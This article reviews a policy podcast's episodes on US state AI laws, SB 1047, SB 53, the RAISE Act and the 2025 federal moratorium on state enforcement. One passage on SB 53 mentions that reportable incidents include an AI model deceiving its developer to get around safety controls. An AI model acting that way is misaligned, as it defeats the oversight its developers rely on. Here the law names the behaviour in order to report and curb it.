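# The Sunday Show's coverage of US state AI laws and federal preemption

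## The podcast and the dispute over who regulates AI

The Tech Policy Press Podcast, called The Sunday Show until 2025, is an interview show about technology and democracy from Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication in the United States. Since September 2024, some of its episodes have covered a dispute over whether the states or Congress should write the country's rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Several states have passed AI laws, but Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive one. Large AI companies and the Trump administration want federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws.

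The episodes start with SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Later episodes cover a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, Colorado's law against discrimination by automated systems, and an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in December 2025. In June 2026 the show discussed the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that would set federal rules for advanced AI and preempt some state laws.

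### History, funding and hosts

Justin Hendrix, the chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, usually hosts the podcast. Hendrix (2021) introduced it in *The Sunday Show* on February 7, 2021, and promised weekly episodes. The podcast's name changed gradually, and the exact date of the switch is unclear. By the end of 2022, Hendrix was writing about "the Tech Policy Press podcast" on the website, but a podcast directory still listed it as Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show* in June 2025. Tech Policy Press had put the present name on the feed's hosting page by mid-October 2025.

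The show comes out weekly "and sometimes more often", according to its own page, Tech Policy Press' *Podcast*. It released almost 100 episodes in 2022 (Hendrix, 2022, *The Top 20 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2022*) and 86 in 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *Top 15 Most Listened Tech Policy Press Podcasts in 2025*).

Hendrix founded Tech Policy Press with Bryan Jones, now its board chairman, and they supplied much of the early money. Most of its funding now comes from foundations and readers. For 2025, it lists grants from Reset.tech, the Omidyar Network and the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, plus a charitable donation from DuckDuckGo, a search company. The list doesn't include amounts or a separate figure for the podcast. In its appeal to donors, *Help us build a pro-democracy movement for tech and tech policy*, the organization rules out business sponsorship, promises to disclose donors above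 $5,000 in its public filings, and states that donors have no say over what it publishes.

As the title of that appeal suggests, Tech Policy Press has a cause, and its main concerns include concentrated power and the effects of technology on civil rights. These concerns affect which questions the podcast raises and whom it invites, but they don't commit the publication to a position on preemption. Tech Policy Press also runs news and opinion articles, and the same people sometimes appear both there and on the podcast. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, wrote an opinion piece for the site against Trump's executive order shortly before discussing the order on the podcast.

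Hendrix spent more than a decade at The Economist, in roles that included vice president for business development and innovation, and then led NYC Media Lab, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile *Justin Hendrix*. Cristiano Lima-Strong hosts or reports several of the episodes on state AI laws. *Washington Post's Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press* (Roush, 2025) announced his hiring as associate editor in February 2025. He had written a technology policy newsletter at The Washington Post and, before that, covered congressional debates on antitrust and privacy for Politico. He later became a senior editor at Tech Policy Press, though the staff list on its website does not include him.

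### How the episodes work

Most of the episodes on this subject are interviews. In July 2025, Lima-Strong asked two experts to assess state AI policy after the Senate dropped the ten-year moratorium. Some guests are lawmakers. For *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) invited both sponsors of the House draft, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan was free that week, so the episode gives only her account of the bipartisan bill, but Hendrix put critics' objections to her, and a written introduction names groups on both sides.

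The guests on an August 2025 episode about Colorado were local reporters. Statehouse reporters know which legislators and lobbyists moved a bill, while national experts often don't.

The editors also interview each other. In *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate?* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025), Hendrix questions Lima-Strong, who reported on the story. There is no outside guest, so the episode presents the debate through clips from congressional hearings, in which Obernolte speaks for the moratorium and Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, speaks against it. The moratorium reminded Lima-Strong, who has reported on Congress for years, of hearings he covered in 2019, when members of both parties discussed a moratorium on facial recognition itself rather than on laws regulating it.

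Tech Policy Press posts what it calls lightly edited transcripts of these conversations. The transcripts make the episodes easy to check and quote, but they contain errors. In the June 2026 transcript, Trahan says that graduate unemployment correlates with advances in AI, "but the causal link is proven". The "but" only makes sense if Trahan said the link was not proven.

State AI laws take up a small share of the podcast's output, with at least five of the 86 episodes in 2025 dealing with them. Four covered the moratorium, state policy after its defeat, Colorado and the executive order. The fifth, a January preview of state technology policy, still went out on Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*. Only the interview with Sylvain about the executive order made the list of the year's 15 most-heard episodes, in tenth place. The top episode was about a European fine against Elon Musk's social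 network X, and the ninth was about Trump's AI action plan, a federal document that touches on state regulation in passing.

The episode ranked tenth, a respectable place given that it had been out for only two weeks when Hendrix published the list. Hendrix gave no listener numbers, so the size of its audience is unknown. Of the 30 episodes Tech Policy Press released between January 25 and May 31, 2026, none appears from its title and summary to have been mainly about state AI laws. The interview with Trahan followed in June.

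### Preemption and moratorium

Congress and the states often make law on the same subject. Under the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explain that this can happen because the two conflict or because Congress intends to be the only regulator of a whole field. Congress can also say in a statute that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption. If Congress forbade states to set labeling rules for chatbots, a state's chatbot labeling law would remain in its code, but the state could no longer enforce it.

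Courts often decide how far a federal override reaches. Judges have traditionally presumed that Congress does not mean to displace a state's historic powers over health, safety and welfare unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". A vague preemption clause may therefore override fewer state laws than its sponsors hoped. Frazier and Thierer add that lawyers disagree about whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law.

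Congress also has to decide what, if anything, to put in place of state rules. It can set a minimum standard and let states go further, which is how Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes the Clean Air Act. It can make the federal standard the only one, or it can block state rules without replacing them. The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have taken the last approach, barring states from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years without setting any federal AI standards.

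Commentators disagree about whether the moratorium counts as preemption. Alvarez, who writes for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium temporarily pauses a state's authority and leaves its statutes on the books. Frazier and Thierer, who think some limits on state AI laws are necessary, classify the moratorium as express preemption with a ten-year term. They seem to be right on the law, because a federal statute that forbids enforcement binds the states through the Supremacy Clause however long it lasts. Alvarez accepts that the moratorium would have worked much like broad preemption in practice. Preemption can also have an end date, as in the Great American AI Act, where it would expire after three years.

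The main disagreement is over whether the public gets a federal rule in exchange for preemption. Trahan told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium, and I won't sign onto that". Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress has done this before, with good results. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from blocking telephone and data services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. Congress wrote no substitute for what either law removed. They also point out that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already apply to AI. Alvarez answers that the tax law dealt with one well-defined activity, whereas the moratorium would have covered hiring, health care, housing and elections. That seems a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't address how much protection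 the general laws provide.

A president cannot preempt state law by executive order. The Supremacy Clause gives force to the laws that Congress passes, and an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. Trump's order of December 2025 therefore repealed no state AI law. It can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, and it can direct agencies to attach conditions to grants or write overriding rules, but only where Congress has given them the power. Six months after the order, Jung (2026) concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would still take a bipartisan deal in Congress. Senate voting rules support that conclusion, since legislation outside the special procedure for budget bills generally needs 60 of the 100 votes, more than either party has.

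### The arguments, and two kinds of state bill

Frazier and Thierer argue for one national rule on the basis of cost. Without one, a company that offers the same AI system across the country would have to follow each state's own reporting and audit rules, which small firms can least afford. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Supporters of preemption call separate state rules a "patchwork".

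The case for state action starts from the lack of a comprehensive federal law on either AI or privacy. Alvarez argues that states can respond sooner to new harms and try different approaches, from Utah's light-touch testing programs to the fuller accountability laws of Colorado and California. Congress can then adopt whatever works.

Frazier and Thierer support their case by citing more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. That is weak evidence of a burden on companies, because most bills never pass and, as Alvarez notes, few of the state protections had taken effect by November 2025. The argument for letting states experiment also has a weakness, because a developer cannot easily build a separate model for California, so one large state's experiment can become the rule for everybody.

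The strength of these arguments depends on the type of law, and the podcast's episodes cover two main types. The first is the frontier AI bill, such as SB 1047. A bill of this type might, for example, require every company that spends more than $200 million on training a single AI model to test whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, publish a summary of the results, and tell the state within five days if anyone stole the model. It would apply to a handful of developers and aim to prevent catastrophes, most of which have never happened.

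Suppose a state bill covered landlords who use software to score rental applications. They would have to tell rejected applicants about the software, check every year whether it turned down disabled people more often than others with similar finances, and have a person review a decision on request. This would be an algorithmic discrimination bill, like the Colorado AI Act of 2024. It would apply to thousands of ordinary businesses that never built an AI model. This kind of discrimination is old, but a rejected applicant may have no way of noticing it.

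The moratorium would have caught both, because its text covered AI models and any "automated decision system" whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision. The Great American AI Act would treat them differently. Its federal rules would cover the development of frontier models, as Trahan explained to Hendrix, and states would keep their authority over how people use AI in hiring, housing, health care and credit. Hendrix asked whether a state that wants to act against a companion app that is harming minors would have to regulate only the company that offers the app, and not the developer of the underlying model. Trahan said that states should be able to act, but conceded that clearly distinguishing in law between a model and the products built on it is "genuinely difficult."

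## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The California Assembly passed it on August 28, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. On September 8, while Governor Newsom was still undecided, the podcast spent about half an episode on the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### What the bill would have required

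The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered very few models. A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The bill also covered a modified version of such a model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds each year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

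The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

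The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft and misuse before training it, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included a testing procedure. They had to publish the plan, minus trade secrets and security details, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing a model, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm or materially help someone cause it, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it did not require official approval for a release. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

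The shutdown rule, which opponents called a "kill switch", applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. A company that let anyone download its model did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

SB 1047 would have let employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers take concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and barred the developer from stopping them or retaliating. They could have reported dangers from any AI model, including ones too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

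The attorney general could sue developers for violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation, on top of any damages. The developer's basic duty was to take "reasonable care", so a disaster alone would not have proved a violation.

The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and cybersecurity. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other two members. A state agency would have written the rules on thresholds and audits, subject to the board's approval.

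One short section provided that the new rules would not apply "to the extent that" federal law preempted them, as the Supremacy Clause would have required anyway.

### The September 2024 episode

In *What's Going On In California?*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jesús Alvarado, then a fellow at Tech Policy Press, and Khari Johnson of the nonprofit news site CalMatters. Both journalists live in California and had just published articles on the legislation. Johnson attributed the wave of AI bills to the success of ChatGPT, the number of AI companies in California and state lawmakers' belief that Congress would not act.

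Hendrix found it harder than usual to tell the sides apart. In many policy debates on the podcast, he said, industry opposes a bill and civil society supports it, or the parties split. SB 1047 had critics in both industry and civil society. He compared Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who thought the bill focused too much on catastrophic risk, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought much the same.

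Hanna's position only partly resembles LeCun's. LeCun did dismiss existential risk as an illusion, but in the same post, quoted in *A Look at California's Sweeping AI Safety Bill* (Alvarado, 2024), he also complained that the bill would obstruct open research and open-source AI, so a veto would have satisfied him. Hanna wanted more regulation, aimed at discrimination, which a veto would not have provided. She told CalMatters (2024) that lawmakers should consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, and she wanted government standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors adopt.

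Johnson agreed with Hanna. He thought most lawmakers don't know whether the person advising them works on AI ethics, which deals mainly with proven harms, or on AI safety, which is often more concerned with severe harms that may come.

Wiener had already answered a similar criticism from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, who wrote to him that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that he was worried about new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, and that the legislature was dealing with other harms in separate bills. The bill's text supports his account of the risks, since much of its list of harms concerns people misusing a model. His assurance about the separate bills looked weaker by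 September, because the main bill on discrimination had failed.

Leading scientists disagreed about the danger too. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with LeCun. The podcast covered LeCun's opposition but not Bengio and Hinton's support.

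Hendrix then asked about a letter in which eight Democrats among California's 52 House members urged Newsom to veto the bill. Alvarado said it echoed what the big AI companies were posting on X, and he was confused to see Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, among the signers. Johnson also recognized the companies' talking points. Neither explained the letter's arguments in detail. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that the signers emphasized open-source software, whose developers cannot completely control what users do with it.

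The bill did not demand complete control, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the reach of the "kill switch" among the things opponents had misdescribed. But developers had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models posed no unreasonable risk, which is hard once anyone can download and alter a model. The signers' worry therefore had some basis in the bill's text. Lofgren had also made nearly the same objection as Hanna, whom Hendrix did not consider friendly to the companies. The guests left this out when they portrayed the congressional opposition as echoing industry.

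Johnson was more persuaded by Wiener's comparison with California's 2018 data privacy law. Critics had warned that the law would stifle innovation and drive companies away, and many people had said they would prefer a federal law. Six years later Congress had not passed one. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had similarly warned that SB 1047 might lead businesses to leave the state. Wiener replied to Lofgren that such predictions had always proved false, and that moving would not help a company that still did business in California. The privacy law is good evidence about whether Congress will act, but weaker evidence about how burdensome SB 1047 would be, because following rules on customers' data is different from safety-testing a new model.

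Near the end, Johnson said that people in both AI ethics and AI safety supported the bill's requirements for testing before release and its protection for whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the companies made testing one of their main targets but said little about whistleblowers. Even the members of Congress who wanted a veto had supported some of the bill's provisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation later urged them to pursue these in Congress (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

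Alvarado made some mistakes. He thought the Board of Frontier Models would have two people from industry, two academics and one other appointee, but the final bill provided for nine members and reserved only one seat for industry. In a discussion of whether the European Union's AI Act would slow innovation, he recalled that ChatGPT and Gemini had not been allowed in the UK in the fall of 2023, but the UK had left the EU by then and the act was not yet in force. His written article also put the bill's training threshold at $10 million instead of $100 million. The lower figure would have covered many more developers.

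Preemption came up only in the closing minutes. Alvarado expected other states to copy California and wondered what would happen when Congress finally passed its own law and ran into a "state patch" of regulations. He assumed the federal law would "trump all of them", but a federal law need not override every state rule. Later fights over preemption have largely been about which state rules a federal law should override.

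### The failed bills on discrimination and watermarking

SB 1047 had received most of the publicity, and Hendrix said he worried that he was giving it too much time as well. About halfway through, he turned to bills on AI detection tools, government use of AI, and children. Johnson brought up two that had failed.

AB 2930 was an algorithmic discrimination bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member. Johnson thought its failure showed a lot about the legislature's priorities, and he explained how it failed in his article, though not on the podcast. The original bill would have banned the use of discriminatory AI in areas such as housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a fine of $25,000 per violation, and required developers to assess their systems' effects. The Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it.

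Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on both AB 2930 and SB 1047. But AB 2930 also drew opposition from nearly 100 companies in other industries, including Pfizer and the dating app Bumble, according to CalMatters. SB 1047 would not have applied to these companies. A discrimination bill can have many more opponents because it covers so many ordinary businesses. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Johnson that lawmakers were clearly willing to protect children from AI, and that protecting people from discrimination should be just as easy to agree on.

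AB 3211, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have required watermarks on AI-generated images. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported it, but the state Senate never took it up. Johnson said both authors planned to try again the next year.

Johnson saw the two failures as a missed opportunity to align California with Europe. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the EU's office in San Francisco, had traveled to Sacramento about half a dozen times to advise lawmakers. He had told Johnson that SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211 together would cover most of the EU's AI Act. That seems like an overestimate, because the act also bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. De Graaf was less disappointed. After the session he praised the legislature and told CalMatters that a bill on disclosing training data, which passed, brought California closer to EU policy.

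### Newsom's veto

Johnson told Hendrix that Governor Newsom's decision on SB 1047 was "anyone's guess", though he saw signs of a veto. Newsom had recently signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia, repeatedly announced AI projects for problems such as homelessness, and warned against over-regulation at a symposium in May.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He mentioned innovation too, in keeping with earlier signs that he worried about holding back the industry, and noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI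 companies.

The bill's text supports Newsom's objection about model size. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt. His complaint about the settings where models are used and the decisions they make is less convincing against a bill on catastrophic harm, because a model could help someone build a weapon without making a decision about a job or a loan. AB 2930 addressed critical decisions, but the legislature never sent it to him.

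Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren welcomed the veto but disagreed with him on this point. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said the issue belonged at the federal level, where Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". The states have since moved faster, with California enacting SB 53 and New York enacting the RAISE Act.

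Newsom gave his public reasons in the veto message, but it cannot show how much the lobbying mattered. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which had backed the bill, blamed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Hendrix ended the interview by saying he hoped to have both guests back once the fate of the bills was clear. The show's episode titles through late October include no follow-up on SB 1047, and listings from February to late August show no earlier episode on it. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, released on September 22, Hendrix (2024) talked to Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted AI companies to test the risks of their systems before releasing them widely. Neither mentioned that a bill requiring such tests was awaiting Newsom's decision.

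The podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, followed the bill more closely than The Sunday Show did. It interviewed the bill's author, Wiener, in August (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), and Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto on October 4. Listeners to The Sunday Show heard Wiener's case only from the two reporters.

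## The moratorium in Congress and the state laws it threatened, May to July 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill 215 to 214. Section 43201 of the bill contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Hendrix and Lima-Strong discussed in the May 25 episode. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, and on July 13 the podcast returned to the subject with two experts on state legislation.

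### What section 43201 would have blocked

The section first gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. It then barred states and local governments from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

Lima-Strong said the section exempted "generally applicable" laws. He said its supporters had explained that a state could still use an ordinary consumer protection law against fraud involving AI.

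The US Congress's official text is less reassuring, because it joins the exemption's three conditions with "and", so a law apparently had to meet all of them. The law's main purpose and effect had to be making AI easier to adopt. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as design rules or civil liability, unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same as the fee for comparable systems.

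A law against consumer fraud doesn't make AI easier to adopt, so it would seem to fail the first condition. A court might still have let a state enforce it, reasoning that a fraud law doesn't regulate AI. The phrase "generally applicable" has caused trouble in other proposals too. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means for AI preemption.

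After the Energy and Commerce Committee had considered the section, the House added a second exemption, for any provision of a state law that carried a criminal penalty. If a state law made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes and also fined AI companies that failed to label their images, the state could have prosecuted the publisher but not collected the fine. Lima-Strong predicted that legislators might respond by criminalizing more AI harms. The exemption would have given them a reason to, even though the measure was meant to lighten regulation.

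### The May episode

Hendrix described the moratorium as potentially "one of the most important tech policy decisions in the US this century". Few state AI laws had taken effect by then, so much of its importance would have come from blocking laws that states had not yet written.

The episode presented the supporters' case through a clip of Representative Obernolte at a committee meeting on May 14. He said that state legislatures had more than a thousand AI bills pending, and asked colleagues to imagine a federal agency having to follow 50 different sets of rules. He also argued that the Constitution gives the power to regulate interstate commerce "exclusively" to Congress. That overstates the law, because courts let states regulate companies that do business across state lines, within limits, unless Congress overrides them. If states had no such power, companies could have challenged their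 AI laws in court, and Congress would not have needed a moratorium.

Obernolte said he did want regulation, but from Congress. Representative Clarke also wanted federal rules, including a privacy law, but she thought it foolish to stop states from protecting people in the meantime. She said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in a year, let alone in ten. She was less convincing when she said that only Trump's "big tech billionaire bros" would benefit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* later quoted the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, and the US Chamber of Commerce. Both worried about what a patchwork of state laws would cost small companies.

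Hendrix was struck by how suddenly the idea appeared. At a Senate hearing in early May, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation. Altman wasn't sure what that meant, but liked a single, light-touch federal approach. Within days, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed the moratorium. Lima-Strong called the speed "pretty staggering". Republicans had been trying unsuccessfully for years to override state privacy laws.

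The episode had no outside guest to ask Obernolte what federal rules he had in mind, or to ask Clarke how companies should cope with 50 states' laws. After the moratorium failed, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) brought outside guests onto another podcast, *Scaling Laws*, including Adam Thierer, who favors limits on state AI laws, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

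### How the Senate changed the moratorium and then dropped it

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. Lima-Strong explained that the House had included the $500 million for computer systems to make the moratorium look like a budget matter, and that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, would have to decide whether this was enough.

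It probably wasn't, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to comply with the moratorium to receive funds from a $42.45 billion broadband expansion program, to which the bill would add $500 million.

The parliamentarian cleared this version but then reopened the review. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake, while Democrats feared that all of the program's funding was. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported on June 27 that the text would have to state plainly that the older funding was not at risk.

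On June 30, the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also thought that AI companies could themselves have sued to stop a state from enforcing its laws. If they were right, Cruz's version was closer to the House's ban than descriptions of it as an optional grant suggested.

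Many Republicans opposed the moratorium. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents in her statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Business groups and some conservative organizations backed Cruz. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended a temporary pause as a way of "getting regulation right over getting it fast".

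Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the most important opponent of the moratorium. The May episode had played a clip of her defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians and other artists from AI imitation. She said "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress passed a preemptive law. Lima-Strong named her and Josh Hawley of Missouri as the Republican senators to watch. He wondered whether they would hold out against Trump's main bill or settle for an exemption, perhaps one for the Tennessee law.

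At the end of June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz, but she later backed out. The deal would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so the new wording would probably have failed to protect the law Blackburn wanted to save.

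Blackburn gave up on the deal the next day. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the provision, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

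That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself urged senators to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, so the 99 included senators who supported the idea. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4, the Republicans' target date, which Lima-Strong had doubted Congress would meet.

Lima-Strong's other forecasts were good. He had expected Blackburn to resist and others to try to overcome her resistance with exemptions. He had also said that a defeat would not end the effort, which might resume in a separate bill from Cruz or in one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Guthrie promised to keep trying, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, and Republicans tried to use the defense bill later in 2025.

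### The July episode

Lima-Strong (2025) interviewed Scott Babwah Brennen, who studies technology policy at New York University, and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, for *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*. Lima-Strong first asked what states had done, leaving the moratorium for later.

Brennen's answer weakened one of Obernolte's arguments. People had emphasized the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in 2025, he said, but states had passed only a couple of dozen. Many of the measures he described from the previous year would barely affect AI companies. Some created commissions to study AI or gave universities money for AI programs. Others required labels on deceptive political ads or banned AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

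Tsukayama had noticed more bills on AI in the workplace and on pricing algorithms, which drew in groups that don't usually work on technology legislation. She also thought states should be stricter about their own use of AI. Officials treat it as a purchasing matter, but she argued that buying software that picks out people for extra review is different from buying a printer, because the government is in effect making rules.

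Algorithmic discrimination bills had attracted some Republican support in earlier years, Brennen said, but had become a partisan issue. He suspected that the word "discrimination" now reminded conservatives of "woke ideology". His main example was Texas, where Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill much like Colorado's law. After objections from his own party and from civil society groups, Brennen said, Capriglione kept the bill's name but rewrote it to deal mainly with the government's use of AI.

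Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators from several states had been developing these bills together in a group hosted by the Future of Privacy Forum, but the group had separated from the forum after criticism that Brennen tentatively attributed to Cruz. Tsukayama added that some legislators were waiting to see whether Colorado would weaken its law. These bills were struggling even though the federal moratorium had failed.

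Tsukayama still expected states to keep legislating, and she made the episode's best case for letting them. She described one state taking a "big swing" and learning who objects and why, after which another state adjusts its bill. This method is slow and can produce conflicting rules, but Congress had offered little in its place. Tsukayama, a former reporter, remembered people predicting a federal privacy law in 2010. She doubted that Congress could again propose to override state law and "replace it with nothing". The Great American AI Act, which combines preemption with federal rules, fits that prediction.

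Nobody on the episode spoke for the companies or defended the moratorium. Tsukayama warned that companies might support weak bills full of exemptions, and Lima-Strong saw the months of debate over a moratorium as a sign of how successful the companies' lobbying had been. But Tsukayama didn't favor every state law, and worried that age checks for websites and compulsory labels on AI-generated material could restrict free speech.

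### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The two frontier AI bills Brennen discussed are a good test of whether states learn from each other. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. According to Brennen, its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, tried to address the main objections to California's SB 1047 and left out that bill's more unpopular provisions. Scott Wiener then strengthened his new California bill, SB 53, with provisions like those in RAISE.

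Brennen was right that Wiener's bill had grown. A California Legislature analysis lists the duty to publish safety plans among the changes made in the Assembly. It is harder to tell how much of this came from New York. As Brennen acknowledged, Wiener credited a group of experts that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group's final report, published on June 17, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The New York vote came in the same month, so the timing fits either explanation.

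RAISE also stayed closer to SB 1047 than Brennen's summary suggested. The version that passed in June banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). SB 1047 had contained a similar ban.

Neither bill was law when the episode came out, and Brennen warned that vetoes were still possible. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. It keeps SB 1047's threshold for training operations, drops the one for cost, and reserves its strictest rules for developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect models from theft, and handle risks from models used only internally. They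 must review it every year.

Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how involved outside evaluators were. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

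SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. It doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, and it doesn't require outside audits or a means of shutting models down. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's maximum for a first violation involving a newly trained model would have been at least $10 million. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on safety risks, while SB 1047's extended to contractors and unpaid advisers.

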